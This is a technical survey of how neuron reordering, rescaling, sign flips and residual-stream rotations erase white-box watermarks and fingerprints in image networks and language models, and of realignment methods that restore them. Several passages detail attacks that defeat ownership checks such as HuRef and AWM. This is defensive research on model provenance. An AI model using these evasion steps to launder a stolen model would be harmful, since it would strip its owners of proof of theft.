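Even the lowest figures are enough to identify a customer. With 8 of 64 bytes correct, the probability that the match is due to chance is about 10⁻⁸. The figures are averages over 100 marked models, except that Fernandez and colleagues fine-tuned only one. Rounding changed the output slightly because LLaMA stores weights as 16-bit numbers. The most likely next token changed in about 0.2% of cases for each kind of edit alone and in 1.77% for all three together.

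The scheme's weakness is that a customer can apply new edits of the same kinds, which also leave the model's outputs unchanged. Fernandez and colleagues acknowledge this but report no measurements of it. Redoing one kind of edit erases only the bytes that kind carries, but a customer who knows all the kinds can erase the whole message. The provider could still show that the model is an unauthorized copy, but not who leaked it.

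Realignment would not recover a watermark stored in the order of the neurons. If the customer shuffles the neurons at random, every final order is equally likely, whatever order the provider chose, and comparing the copy with the original reveals only the final order. An ordinary watermark, such as that of Uchida and colleagues, stores its message in the weights' values, which the verifier can read again after restoring the order.

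Marks in the normalization scales are even more fragile. Multiplying the scales into the next matrices gives the same result for every customer's copy, apart from rounding. SliceGPT (Ashkboos et al.) does this before rotating a model, so an honest customer who compresses a model with it would accidentally erase that part of the mark.

### Tests on language model watermarks

Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025) compare three watermarks in *Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models*. They list EmMark, a scheme for compressed language models, as vulnerable to reordering, rescaling and invertible matrices in attention. They list the marks of Fernandez and colleagues as vulnerable to reordering but resistant to the other two changes. They list their own scheme, which hides a message in the embedding matrix, as passing in every category.

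These verdicts come without detection rates, so they are weaker evidence than the image-network experiments. The verdict on Fernandez and colleagues' scheme can't hold for every version of it, since a new rescaling erases a mark encoded in the scales. Guo and colleagues' extractor first restores the order of the embedding entries by matching each one to the most similar entry in the original. This can undo a permutation but not a rotation of the stream.

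### Tests on language model fingerprints

More measurements exist for fingerprints, which identify a copy by features the model already has rather than by an embedded message. In *Ghost in the Transformer*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) edited copies of Llama-2-7B by reordering feed-forward neurons and by rotating and rescaling the attention matrices. They compared the copies with the original using several scores.

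PCS, a score calculated from the weights, was 0.9986 for Vicuna, a fine-tuned version of Llama 2. It fell to 0.60 for the rescaled copy and 0.39 for the reordered one. Two unrelated models scored 0, so the edits weakened this evidence without removing it. The remaining similarity may come from the embedding matrix, which the edits that Wang and colleagues describe don't change. Their own fingerprint, which uses products such as *QK*ᵀ, stayed at 0.98 or higher for both copies. REEF, which compares activations, stayed at 1.00.

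*FNF* (2026) also reports that its fingerprint still detected the shared origin after reordering followed by rescaling, in tests with versions of Llama 2, Vicuna, Qwen2.5 and ChatGLM3.

In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) used a stronger attack that rotated the residual stream, replaced all the normalization scales, and corrected the other matrices to match. Their main target was HuRef, a fingerprint designed to withstand function-preserving changes. HuRef compares three products of matrices, such as *EQK*ᵀ*E*ᵀ, in which many edits cancel. The table compares four models with Llama-2-7B. The last two columns give p-values, where a value near 0 indicates copying.

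| Model | HuRef's three scores | Test on feed-forward weights | Test on matched activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 1.00, 0.99, 0.99 | about 0 | about 0 |
| Rotated Vicuna | 0.16, 0.09, 0.10 | 0.69 | about 0 |
| Rotated Llama-2-7B | 0.08, 0.09, 0.10 | 0.52 | about 0 |
| AmberChat (independent) | 0.13, −0.01, 0.02 | 0.46 | 0.94 |

After the attack, neither HuRef nor the test on feed-forward weights could distinguish copies from an independent model. The rotated Llama model still gave the same outputs as the original. The proof leaves out rotary encoding, although the attack also rotates queries and keys. This doesn't affect the HuRef result, because rotating the stream and replacing the scales is enough to defeat HuRef.

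Rotation alone leaves *EQK*ᵀ*E*ᵀ unchanged, since *E* becomes *ER* and *Q* becomes *R*ᵀ*Q*. But HuRef ignores the normalization scales, so corrections for the new scales remain in *Q* and *K* and change the product. Judging from the formulas, a simple fix would be to multiply each model's scales into the next matrices before calculating the scores.

Zhu and colleagues designed a test on matched activations for such attacks, and it detected every rotated copy. The test runs text through both models and pairs up their feed-forward neurons twice, once by their gate values and once by their up values. In a copy, both pairings agree. An attacker can't easily break this agreement, because a neuron's gate and up weights have to move together and feed-forward neurons can't be mixed with each other.

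## Restoring neuron order from responses to probe inputs

Reordering moves a neuron to a new position, and rescaling multiplies its activation by a constant. Neither edit changes which inputs activate the neuron strongly, weakly or not at all. A verifier can therefore feed the same inputs to the owner's model and the suspect model and use the responses to pair up their neurons. These inputs are called probe inputs or probes, or triggers in some papers. Once the verifier knows the pairs, it can undo the reordering and rescaling, a step called realignment, and run the ordinary extractor.

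### Telling the three neurons apart

Suppose an attacker swaps neurons A and B in the three-neuron network and multiplies C's incoming weights by 4. The extractor now gets the averages −1, 2 and 2 and reads 111 instead of 100. The verifier, who doesn't know what the attacker did, starts with the probes (1, 1) and (−1, 1).

| Neuron | (1, 1) | (−1, 1) | (1, −2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's A | 4 | 0 | 1 |
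| Owner's B | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Owner's C | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Suspect's first | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Suspect's second | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Suspect's third | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The suspect's first neuron must be B, because only B responds to (−1, 1). The other two can't be told apart yet, because both give the responses 4 and 0, which are multiples of A's responses and also of C's.

The probe (1, −2) distinguishes A from C because A responds four times as strongly to (1, 1) as to (1, −2), while C responds equally to both. The suspect's second neuron is therefore A, and its third is C, scaled by 4. The verifier moves A back to first place, divides C's incoming weights by 4 and multiplies its outgoing weight by 4. The averages are again 2, −1 and 0.5, and the extractor reads 100.

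Real networks also contain such ties. De Sousa Trias and colleagues found two neurons in an image classifier whose activations were proportional on the examined images, although their weights were almost uncorrelated. The neurons' weighted sums differed, but ReLU removed the differences.

### Neuron codes from crafted inputs

*Fostering the Robustness of White-Box Deep Neural Network Watermarks by Neuron Alignment* (Li, Wang and Zhu, 2021) describes its method as the first defense against reordering. The method gives every neuron in the watermarked layer a binary code.

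1. The owner sorts the layer's activations on training data, splits them into a lower and an upper half, and averages each half. In the tested networks, the averages were about 0 and 2.5, and they stand for the bits 0 and 1.
2. The owner assigns each neuron a code with one bit per probe. The codes come from an error-correcting scheme, so they differ from each other in many positions.
3. The owner adjusts each probe's pixels until every neuron's activation is close to 0 or 2.5, as its code requires. The network's weights stay fixed.
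4. The verifier feeds the probes to the suspect model, rounds each activation to 0 or 2.5, and looks up the closest code.

Seven probes would be enough to give 128 neurons different codes, since 2⁷ = 128. Li, Wang and Zhu used 160 so that the verifier could correct errors caused by fine-tuning, and they calculated that it could do so with up to 40% of the bits flipped. But their formula gives an upper limit, which actual codes may not reach. In any set of 128 codes with 160 bits each, at least two codes differ in 80 positions or fewer, so correction is guaranteed for at most 39 wrong bits, or 24%.

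In a shuffled layer of 128 neurons, the crafted probes put 98.4% of the neurons back in place. The probes probably missed the rest because about 2% of neurons always output zero, so no probe could give them a code. Training images, random noise and images from other datasets placed only 1.0% to 2.3% of the neurons correctly, little better than guessing. These low figures are surprising because reordering alone doesn't change any neuron's response, so the verifier should confuse only neurons that have the same code.

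Li, Wang and Zhu also made a more robust set of probes by optimizing them on the original model and six fine-tuned or pruned copies at once. The table gives the percentage of ownership checks that succeeded on ResNet-18, first with the standard probes and then with the more robust ones. Without realignment, the success rate was 0% in every case.

| Scheme | Reordering | Fine-tuning and reordering | Pruning and reordering |
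|---|---|---|---|
| Uchida and colleagues | 95.7 / 95.5 | 69.4 / 90.3 | 54.4 / 74.3 |
| DeepIPR | 95.1 / 95.1 | 74.3 / 75.2 | 67.9 / 76.5 |
| Greedy Residuals | 98.3 / 98.0 | 82.7 / 87.4 | 77.7 / 82.6 |
| MTLSign | 99.1 / 98.6 | 79.9 / 87.9 | 75.4 / 83.9 |

Rescaling would defeat the codes. If an attacker divides every activation by 10, a response of 2.5 becomes 0.25 and the verifier rounds it to 0, so all neurons have the same code. Li, Wang and Zhu suggest normalizing the parameters first or using fewer activation levels, but they report no test of either and already use only two levels.

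De Sousa Trias and colleagues object that the method never places every neuron correctly and that its designers tested it only on early layers. They also crafted a single input to give every neuron a different output, but with it they placed only 10% of the neurons correctly after 1% more training. When they instead used a separate input for each neuron, the method withstood every modification they tried, but the stored inputs took up more space than the model.

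### How NeuronMap matches responses

Li and colleagues proposed NeuronMap in 2023, in the same paper as their reordering and rescaling attack. NeuronMap compares the responses directly instead of using the codes.

1. The owner feeds the probes to the watermarked model and stores the marked layer's responses in a matrix *Y*, with one row per neuron and one column per probe.
2. The verifier feeds the same probes to the suspect model and records a second matrix, *Y*′.
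3. The verifier takes each row *s* of *Y*′ in turn and compares it with every row *y* of *Y* that has no partner yet. For each comparison, the best scaling factor is β = (*s*·*y*)/(*y*·*y*), and the remaining distance is |*s* − β*y*|². The row with the smallest distance becomes the partner of *s*.
4. The verifier puts the suspect's neurons in the owner's order and divides out the factors.
5. The verifier runs the scheme's ordinary extractor.

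In the example, the suspect's third neuron has responses (4, 0, 4). The best factor for scaling A's responses (4, 0, 1) to match them is 20/17, or about 1.18, which leaves a distance of about 8.5. For C's responses (1, 0, 1), the best factor is 4 and the distance is 0. The distance equals |*s*|²(1 − cos²θ), where θ is the angle between the two rows, so the choice of partner depends on the pattern of responses, not their size.

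With enough probes, a verifier could also solve *Y*′ = *MY* for the attacker's matrix *M*. Li and colleagues rejected this because fine-tuning disturbs the responses, and the solution would then mix neurons instead of pairing them. Their row-by-row search always produces pairs, but an early wrong match can take a neuron away from its true partner. Zhu and colleagues avoid this in their test for language models by choosing the set of pairs with the highest total similarity.

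### Why weight-reading schemes need two realigned layers

A scheme that reads activations, such as DeepSigns, only needs the marked layer realigned, but a scheme that reads weights also needs the preceding layer realigned. Suppose a marked neuron has weights of 0.5 and 2 for two neurons in the preceding layer. If the attacker swaps those two neurons, the weights become 2 and 0.5, but the marked neuron's activation stays the same for every input, so its responses can't reveal the swap.

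The verifier also has to run the matching procedure on the preceding layer, which doubles the time. It can skip the layers before that because the probes enter at the network's input, where the attacker can't change the order. In the three-neuron example, the preceding layer is the input, so one realignment is enough.

With batch normalization, an attacker can also flip the signs of a neuron's incoming weights or rescale them without changing its activation after ReLU. NeuronMap would then match the neuron correctly but not detect the change to its weights. Li and colleagues didn't test these edits, since their attack uses a single positive factor for all of a neuron's parameters.

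A verifier could find the missing factor by comparing each matched pair's weighted sums before normalization. Matching neurons by these sums alone would be risky if negative factors are allowed. In the example, B's weighted sum is always −2 times C's, so the two would be tied, even though their activations after ReLU differ.

### Recovery on six networks

Li and colleagues tested NeuronMap on the same six networks and five verifiers they had used to test their attack. The attack had lowered every AUC to 0.59 or less. NeuronMap returned every AUC to 1.00, whether they used 10, 20, 50 or 100 probes. Applying NeuronMap to the independent models did not make the verifiers accept more of them.

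A harder test applied these edits after fine-tuning or fine-pruning, which change the responses themselves. The table gives the range of AUCs across the six networks, with 100 random probes for NeuronMap.

| Verifier | Fine-pruning only, ordinary check | Fine-pruning, reordering and rescaling, NeuronMap | Fine-tuning, reordering and rescaling, NeuronMap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uchida and colleagues | 0.93–1.00 | 0.94–1.00 | 1.00 |
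| MTLSign | 0.99–1.00 | 0.99–1.00 | 1.00 |
| DeepSigns | 0.96–1.00 | 0.96–0.99 | 0.98–1.00 |
| DeepJudge-1 | 0.95–1.00 | 0.95–1.00 | 1.00 |
| DeepJudge-2 | 0.94–1.00 | 0.94–1.00 | 1.00 |

The first two columns are almost the same, so fine-pruning caused nearly all of the remaining loss. On ResNet-34, for example, the bit error rate (BER) of Uchida and colleagues' scheme rose by 5.4 percentage points with fine-pruning alone and by 5.7 points with reordering, rescaling and NeuronMap added.

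For some verifiers, the match with the owner's evidence even improved. Fine-tuning can make a neuron's activations larger or smaller overall, and NeuronMap divides out this change along with the attacker's scaling factor.

### Choosing the probes

Li and colleagues compared training images, random inputs and crafted inputs as probes. As in the earlier method, they assigned each neuron a code, then optimized the crafted probes, without changing the network, until the neurons' responses came close to these codes. All three recovered the order perfectly when the attacker only reordered and rescaled neurons. After fine-tuning or fine-pruning, the crafted probes did worse than the other two at every number of probes tested.

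They attribute this to the extreme responses that crafted probes produce in the neurons. These responses are easy to tell apart in the original model, but they shift more when the weights change, which led to more outliers in the estimated factors. Making the crafted probes also usually took longer than matching the neurons, and it took prohibitively long for complex networks.

More probes generally reduced the error after fine-tuning, so Li and colleagues recommend using many random ones, which take almost no effort to make and don't reveal the owner's training data. By contrast, Li, Wang and Zhu reported only 2.3% accuracy with random noise. One difference is that NeuronMap keeps the exact responses, whereas their earlier method rounds them to two levels.

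Matching the neurons takes little computation. The largest layer tested, with 3,072 neurons, requires about 4.7 million comparisons between rows of 100 numbers. Riaño and colleagues, who match neurons by their responses in spiking networks, needed about 13 seconds for 128 neurons. *Why Neural Structural Obfuscation Can't Kill White-Box Watermarks for Good!* uses probes to find redundant neurons and reports times mostly well under a minute.

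### Tests on other kinds of models

Riaño and colleagues reordered 128 neurons in a small spiking network carrying a 32-bit message, which raised the bit error rate (BER) to 43.8%. Matching the neurons by their responses to ordinary inputs, without the secret key, brought it back to 0. When they combined reordering with fine-tuning and pruning, the recovered message had at most one wrong bit. To check that matching doesn't simply produce whatever order fits the message, they applied the same procedure to an unrelated model, and its BER stayed at 53.1%.

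Some units respond identically to each other on every input, so no number of probes can tell them apart. In *HDMark*, Poursiami, Tahmasivand and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in hyperdimensional classifiers, which are lightweight models for small devices. An encoder turns each input into a list of 10,000 numbers, and the model picks the class whose stored list is most similar. The owner hides a 64-bit message in the stored lists. An attacker can reorder the entries and flip their signs in both the encoder and the stored lists without changing any prediction.

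The verifier feeds probes to the original and suspect encoders and pairs the entries whose values are most strongly correlated. A negative correlation reveals a sign flip. The table shows the results for three training methods. A successful check requires at least 45 of the 64 bits, or 70.3%.

| Training method | Bits recovered before the attack | After the attack | After realignment | Successful checks after realignment |
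|---|---|---|---|---|
| OnlineHD | 90.3% | 49.4% | 90.3% | 100% |
| Vanilla | 96.2% | 50.4% | 84.1% | 95% |
| AdaptHD | 91.1% | 48.7% | 74.3% | 79% |

In OnlineHD's encoder, every entry varies with the input, so realignment works fully. In the encoder used for the other two, roughly half the entries never change. The verifier can't tell where these entries belong, but most checks still succeed because the watermark is spread over all 10,000 entries. A scheme that stored each bit in a single entry would lose the bits stored in the unchanging ones.

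### What the verifier stores and what the attacker could learn

With NeuronMap, the owner's evidence also includes the probes and the stored responses. For a 3,072-neuron layer of RoBERTa-Large and 100 probes, the response matrix has 307,200 numbers. At 32 bits each, they take up about 1.2 megabytes, roughly a thousandth of the size of the whole network. A weight-reading scheme needs a second matrix for the preceding layer.

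In a dispute, the owner sends this material and the secret key to a judge. The judge obtains the suspect model independently, so the owner doesn't have to hand over the original model. Li and colleagues require a confidential channel between the owner and the judge, which they consider a normal assumption for white-box watermarks.

An attacker who learns the probes could add a component that recognizes them and suppresses the layer's responses to them. Ordinary inputs would pass through unchanged, but the verifier would get useless response patterns. Li and colleagues consider this threat limited because the attacker would have to modify the architecture and could block only the exposed probes.

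Their reply is less convincing for random probes. An attacker who knows that verifiers use random noise could block all noisy images without having seen the specific probes. A judge who inspects the architecture would still see the extra component. Training images would be harder to block because they look like ordinary inputs.

An owner who still has the watermarked model can also choose new probes for each dispute and record new responses. Riaño and colleagues use a stored copy of the protected model in this way, so their matching inputs don't have to be secret. They also tested an attacker who trained the suspect model to make its neurons' responses more alike. Matching still paired 98.4% of the neurons correctly, and the message had no errors. After ordinary fine-tuning, it paired only 82.8% correctly, so a more aggressive version of the attack might do more damage.

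## Restoring neuron order from the weights

An owner who still has the watermarked model can use it as a reference and match neurons by their weights, without running either network on probe inputs. A reordered neuron keeps its incoming weights, and a rescaled one keeps their proportions. For each neuron in the reference model, the owner looks for the neuron in the suspect model whose incoming weights are most nearly proportional. This can separate neurons that respond alike but have different weights.

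### Comparing the directions of incoming weights

The cosine similarity of two lists of weights *u* and *v* is *u*·*v* / (|*u*||*v*|), where |*u*| is the length of *u*, the square root of the sum of its squared weights. It is 1 if one list is a positive multiple of the other, −1 if it is a negative multiple, and near 0 for most unrelated lists. Multiplying *v* by a positive number doesn't change the similarity, because it multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction equally.

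The table shows this applied to the suspect model from the previous section, where an attacker swapped A and B and multiplied C's incoming weights by 4.

| Owner's neuron | Suspect's first (−2, 0) | Suspect's second (3, 1) | Suspect's third (4, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (3, 1) | −0.95 | 1 | 0.95 |
| B (−2, 0) | 1 | −0.95 | −1 |
| C (1, 0) | −1 | 0.95 | 1 |

The largest number in each row identifies the right neuron. The products *u*·*v* alone would mislead the verifier because C's weights have grown. These products add up to 18 for the correct pairs but to 19 if the matches for A and C are swapped.

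In *Find the Lady*, De Sousa Trias and colleagues use the same rule, picking the suspect neuron with the highest cosine similarity for each original neuron. The two neurons they found with proportional activations had a cosine similarity of only −0.02 between their weights, so this rule can tell them apart. They argue that if two neurons have identical weights, their order doesn't matter. That is true for the incoming weights, but the outgoing weights may differ, and a watermark in the next layer may depend on the neurons' order. A verifier can break such a tie by comparing the outgoing weights.

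If the attacker flips a neuron's sign, its similarity with the original is −1, so a search for the highest value would pick another neuron. The verifier can instead search for the highest absolute value and use the sign to tell whether the attacker flipped the neuron. In the example, this creates a tie between B and C, whose incoming weights point in opposite directions. Such ties are unlikely in a layer with thousands of weights per neuron, unless someone creates them deliberately.

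### From the first layer to the last

Comparing weights position by position works only if the columns of the two matrices are in the same order. The verifier therefore starts at the network's input, where the attacker can't change the order.

1. Match the neurons of the first hidden layer by the absolute cosine similarity of their incoming weights.
2. For each pair, find the sign of the similarity and the ratio of the two lengths, and undo the flip and the rescaling.
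3. Put the neurons in the owner's order, and reorder and rescale the next layer's columns to match.
4. Repeat with the next layer, whose columns now agree with the owner's.

Rescaling a neuron doesn't change the cosine similarity of its own incoming weights, but it can lower the similarity for neurons in the next layer. Suppose a second-layer neuron has weights (2, 1), and the attacker scales up the first of its two input neurons by 10 and divides the matching weight by 10 to compensate. The weights become (0.2, 1), and their similarity to the original falls to 0.61. It returns to 1 once the verifier undoes the scaling in that column.

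If batch normalization follows the layer, the incoming and outgoing weights can have unrelated scaling factors, so the ratio of lengths gives only the incoming factor. If the attacker has scaled γ and the outgoing weights by reciprocal factors, the ratio of the new γ to the old one, ignoring signs, gives the correction for the next layer.

The algorithm in *Find the Lady* restores the neurons' order but not their scale. De Sousa Trias and colleagues treat changes in scale as a threat to the model's integrity. Someone who scales a neuron's weights without correcting the next layer changes the model's behaviour but leaves every cosine similarity at 1. In their example, a network that labels street scenes no longer detects pedestrians. They propose also comparing the lengths of the weight vectors. An ownership verifier finds the attacker's scaling factors in the same way.

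### One-to-one assignment and Git Re-Basin

Choosing the best match for each neuron separately can select the same suspect neuron twice. Suppose one original neuron has similarities of 0.9 and 0.8 with two suspect neurons, and another has 0.85 and 0.3. The first suspect neuron is the best match for both. The solution is to find the one-to-one assignment with the highest total similarity. Here, it matches the first suspect neuron to the second original neuron, for a total of 0.8 + 0.85 = 1.65 rather than 0.9 + 0.3 = 1.2. This is the linear assignment problem, which standard methods such as the Hungarian algorithm solve exactly and quickly.

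In *Git Re-Basin*, Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) used such assignments to align separately trained networks so that they could average the weights. They looked for the neuron orders that bring all of one network's weights as close as possible to the other's. Each layer's order also affects the next layer's columns, so the orders have to be chosen together. They proved that finding the best orders is NP-hard for networks with more than two weight matrices, so no known efficient method solves every case.

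Their weight-matching algorithm therefore improves one layer at a time:

1. Start with every layer in its existing order.
2. Pick a layer and hold the others fixed. Score each possible pair of neurons by the product of their incoming weights plus the product of their outgoing weights.
3. Solve the linear assignment problem for these scores and reorder the layer.
4. Go through the layers repeatedly, in random order, until nothing changes.

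The algorithm always stops, though not necessarily at the best solution. It usually took a few seconds to a few minutes. Matching activations gave similar results in tests, but matching weights was orders of magnitude faster and needed no data.

A verifier with a stolen copy usually has an easier task than the one in *Git Re-Basin*, which aligns separately trained networks. Those networks have no exact neuron matches, but each neuron in an edited copy has one true counterpart in the original, so the verifier can match the first layer alone and then each later layer in turn. However, a mistake in an early layer puts columns in the wrong place in the next. The verifier has a chance to correct it by also comparing outgoing weights, as *Git Re-Basin* does. Because that method uses plain dot products, the verifier would first have to remove the attacker's scaling.

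### Recovery after noise, compression and fine-tuning

An attacker may also alter the weights so that no pair matches exactly. De Sousa Trias and colleagues tested this on nine networks by reordering the penultimate layer and then applying one of four further changes. When the networks were fine-tuned for up to 10% of the original training time, their method returned every neuron to its original position in all nine.

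The table gives the percentage of neurons in eight of the networks that the method placed correctly after the other three changes. The error in brackets is 100 minus the network's score on its task. The standard deviation of the noise is five times that of the layer's weights.

| Network | Error before | Noise | 4-bit storage | 98% of the layer's weights removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 10 | 100 (27) | 100 (11) | 100 (18) |
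| ResNet-18 | 7 | 100 (37) | 100 (8) | 100 (22) |
| ResNet-50 | 24 | 77.3 (54) | 100 (100) | 93.1 (31) |
| ResNet-101 | 23 | 76.1 (41) | 100 (100) | 91.9 (26) |
| ViT-b-32 | 24 | 100 (37) | 100 (97) | 99.8 (26) |
| MobileNetV3 | 26 | 99.8 (97) | 100 (100) | 97.9 (63) |
| DeepLabV3 | 32 | 92.2 (37) | 100 (47) | 99.6 (34) |
| YOLO-v5n | 49 | 16.1 (98) | 85.5 (100) | 36.5 (53) |

The first six networks classify images, DeepLabV3 labels each pixel of a street scene, and YOLO-v5n detects objects. On the ninth network, the video compressor DVC, the method placed at least 98.4% of neurons correctly in all three tests.

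Matching can work despite so much noise because a neuron has many weights. Noise with five times their standard deviation reduces the similarity between a neuron and its original to about 1/√(1 + 5²) = 0.20. For two unrelated neurons with 2,304 weights each, the similarity typically differs from zero by 1/√2304, or about 0.02. With 64 weights each, it would typically differ by 0.125, which is much closer to the 0.20 of a true match. This may explain the poor results on YOLO-v5n, a very small network.

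In most cases, the network became nearly useless before the method misplaced many neurons, but there were exceptions. Removing 98% of the layer's weights raised YOLO-v5n's error by only four points, but the method misplaced almost two-thirds of the neurons. With twice the noise listed in the table, DeepLabV3 had an error of 40, and the method placed only 12.9% of its neurons correctly.

De Sousa Trias and colleagues attribute the pruning results for YOLO and the ResNets to residual connections, which let information bypass the damaged layer. When they pruned the whole network instead, these models gave results similar to those of the other models. An attacker could still target a single layer that the network hardly needs. This might also destroy the watermark, in which case restoring the neuron order would not help.

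### Three watermarks on three tasks

Restoring neuron order helps an owner only if the extractor then finds the message. De Sousa Trias, Mitrea and colleagues (2023), in *A hitchhiker's guide to white-box neural network watermarking robustness*, tested this with three watermarks: one by Uchida and colleagues, one by Tartaglione and colleagues that hides an image, and DeepSigns. To embed the image, the owner replaces randomly chosen weights throughout the network with the image's pixels before training. An extra loss term keeps these weights nearly unchanged, and their positions are the secret key. The verifier measures the correlation between the recovered image and the original.

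The watermarked models were VGG-16 and ResNet-34 for classification, DeepLabV3 for street scenes, and DVC for video compression. DeepSigns depends on classes, so it was tested only on the two classifiers. The table gives the results after every layer was reordered. The numbers are percentages of matching bits for the first two schemes and correlations multiplied by 100 for the third. Before the attack, every value was 100 or 99.99.

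| Watermark | VGG-16 | ResNet-34 | DeepLabV3 | DVC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uchida and colleagues | 49 | 55 | 68.75 | 37.5 |
| DeepSigns | 62.5 | 68.75 | not tested | not tested |
| Tartaglione and colleagues | 22.5 | 11.0 | 46.4 | 49.6 |

Even a 68.75% match is weak evidence if the message was short. In a 16-bit message, that would be 11 correct bits, and an unrelated model would match at least that many about one time in ten.

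Unlike the other two schemes, the one by Tartaglione and colleagues fails if the attacker reorders the neurons in either a marked layer or the layer before it, because its key lists individual weights. A verifier who restores the neuron order throughout the network corrects both the rows and the columns of the weight matrices, so the same procedure can repair all three schemes.

De Sousa Trias and colleagues report that cosine matching made the watermarks detectable again, including when they combined reordering with noise, pruning, fine-tuning or quantization. They average these results over all networks and attack strengths, which could hide a failure on one network. They also compared how much secret data cosine matching and the earlier method of crafted probes need. For a ResNet-18 layer with 73,728 weights, the earlier method required 163,840 secret numbers. Cosine matching requires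 the original weights instead, which need not be secret if the owner has already published the model.

### Matching language models with AWM

All blocks in a transformer share the same order of the residual stream's dimensions, so a verifier can recover that order from the embedding matrix alone. *AWM* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses this to fingerprint language models.

1. Keep only the tokens that both models have in their vocabularies.
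2. Calculate the absolute cosine similarity between every column of one embedding matrix and every column of the other.
3. Use the Hungarian algorithm to pair the columns, and use the signs of the similarities to undo sign flips.
4. Apply the same order and signs to one model's query and key matrices.
5. Compare these matrices with those of the other model, layer by layer, and average the scores.

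For step 5, Zeng and colleagues use centered kernel alignment (CKA). For each matrix, CKA calculates the dot product of the weight lists for every pair of stream entries, then measures how closely the two matrices' sets of products agree. Rotating the queries or keys changes the individual weights but none of these products, so the verifier doesn't have to find the rotation. Zeng and colleagues use a version that corrects a bias that would otherwise make unrelated matrices look similar.

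The test set had 60 pairs, each containing a base model and a model derived from it. There were ten pairs for each of six kinds of further development, including fine-tuning, pruning and extension to images or sound. Another 90 pairs came from 20 independent models with about 7 or 13 billion parameters. The table compares AWM with three earlier fingerprints.

| Method | AUC | Derived models found at a 1% false-match rate |
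|---|---|---|
| AWM | 1.000 | 100% |
| HuRef | 0.957 | 86.7% |
| PCS | 0.860 | 43.3% |
| REEF | 0.778 | 30.0% |

AWM therefore made no errors on the 150 pairs. Its false-match rate could still be above zero, since a true rate of 3% would fairly often produce no false matches among 90 unrelated pairs. The scores are stronger evidence because no unrelated pair scored above 1.5%, while the related pair of Vicuna and Llama-2-7B scored 99.95%. REEF gave some unrelated pairs scores above 95%.

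Llama-3.2-1B, a much smaller model made from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, was the hardest derived model to identify. Its score was 12 standard deviations above the average for unrelated pairs, compared with about 355 for most fine-tuned models. Qwen2.5-Coder scored 135 standard deviations above that average, even after further training on 5.5 trillion tokens. A comparison takes less than 30 seconds on one graphics card and needs only about 100 shared tokens.

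Zeng and colleagues also edited five models directly by reordering, flipping signs, scaling by a constant, or rotating the queries and keys. AWM detected every copy. However, their analysis assumes that rotations of the residual stream generally can't pass through RMSNorm because of its learned scales. An attacker can fold those scales into the adjacent weights, as SliceGPT does, and then rotate the residual stream. Pairing columns can't undo this rotation, and the tests don't include this attack.

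### A canonical form without a reference model

A verifier can also try to put the suspect model's neurons in a standard order without comparing the model with anything else. To do this, the verifier applies a fixed rule that converts all function-preserving variants of a network to the same version, called the canonical form. The rule must determine both the scale and the order of the neurons.

*Geometric Flow Models over Neural Network Weights* (2025) normalizes the scale of each neuron in a ReLU network by dividing its incoming weights and bias by the length of the incoming weights and multiplying its outgoing weights by the same number. The method still aligns the neuron order with a reference network, but a sorting rule can replace this step. The rule can't sort by the length of the incoming weights, because that length is now 1 for every neuron. *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian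 Neural Network Posteriors* (2023) sorts neurons by their first weight, since many layers have no biases. *On the Expressive Power of Permutation-Equivariant Weight-Space Networks* (2026) sorts by bias.

In the three-neuron example, dividing by length and sorting by the first weight gives the following network.

| Position | Neuron | Incoming weights | Average | Outgoing weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
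| 1 | B | (−1, 0) | −0.5 | 4 |
| 2 | A | (0.95, 0.32) | 0.63 | 3.16 |
| 3 | C | (1, 0) | 0.5 | −1 |

The owner's model and the edited copy both produce this table, because C's factor of 4 disappears when the verifier divides by length.

*The energy landscape of a simple neural network* (2017) scales neurons differently, so that they can be sorted by length. It chooses the scaling factors that minimize the sum of all squared weights. In a network with one hidden layer, if a neuron has incoming length *a* and outgoing length *b*, both lengths become √(*ab*). The new lengths are 1.78 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C, so the order from shortest to longest is C, A, B. In deeper networks, each layer's factors affect the next, and *Equi-normalization of Neural Networks* (2019) finds the minimum by adjusting one layer at a time.

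These rules need additions to handle other edits. If the attacker could have flipped neurons' signs, the rule must also standardize each neuron's sign, for example by making its first nonzero weight positive. If the attacker has added neurons, the verifier must remove them before sorting.

### Ties and small changes in the weights

Sorting fails when two neurons have the same sort value. This is common after pruning if the rule sorts by the first weight, because many first weights are then zero. The rule can break ties using later weights, but a small change in the first weight can still override all the others.

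Near-ties are a problem even in ordinary networks. If 512 sort values are drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, the smallest gap between two of them averages about 1/512², or 0.000004. De Sousa Trias and colleagues measured gaps as small as about 0.00001 when they ranked the neurons of a VGG-16 layer by the sum of their absolute weights. Storing the weights with fewer bits changed the ranking before it reduced the model's accuracy.

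One changed value can also displace many neurons. If a neuron moves from position 100 to position 110, the ten neurons it passes each move by one place, leaving 11 in the wrong position. Cosine matching doesn't have this problem because it compares all of a neuron's weights, and a small change to one neuron doesn't affect how the others match.

A better sorting rule can't remove all of these jumps. Dym, Lawrence and Siegel (2024), in *Equivariant Frames and the Impossibility of Continuous Canonicalization*, prove that every rule for ordering two or more lists of two or more numbers is discontinuous, so an arbitrarily small change in the lists can sometimes make the result jump. For example, suppose two neurons have the weights (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and both weight vectors rotate slowly through half a turn. A continuous rule could never swap the neurons along the way, so the neuron that was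 first at the start would still be first at the end. But the neurons have traded weights by then, and because the rule must order the same pair of weights the same way, it would have to put the other neuron first.

Sorting single numbers is continuous, but sorting neurons by the first of their many weights is not. *When and How to Canonize* (2026) shows that if all the first weights tie and no two neurons are identical, an arbitrarily small change to the weights can produce any of the *n*! possible orders.

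### Why the message does not reappear automatically

Even a perfectly stable canonical form doesn't restore the watermark, because the owner embedded it in the original order and scale. In the example, the canonical averages are −0.5, 0.63 and 0.5, and the extractor's sums are 0, 1.13 and 0.26. The extractor reads 111 instead of 100 because it counts zero as positive. It would read the same wrong message from the owner's model converted to canonical form.

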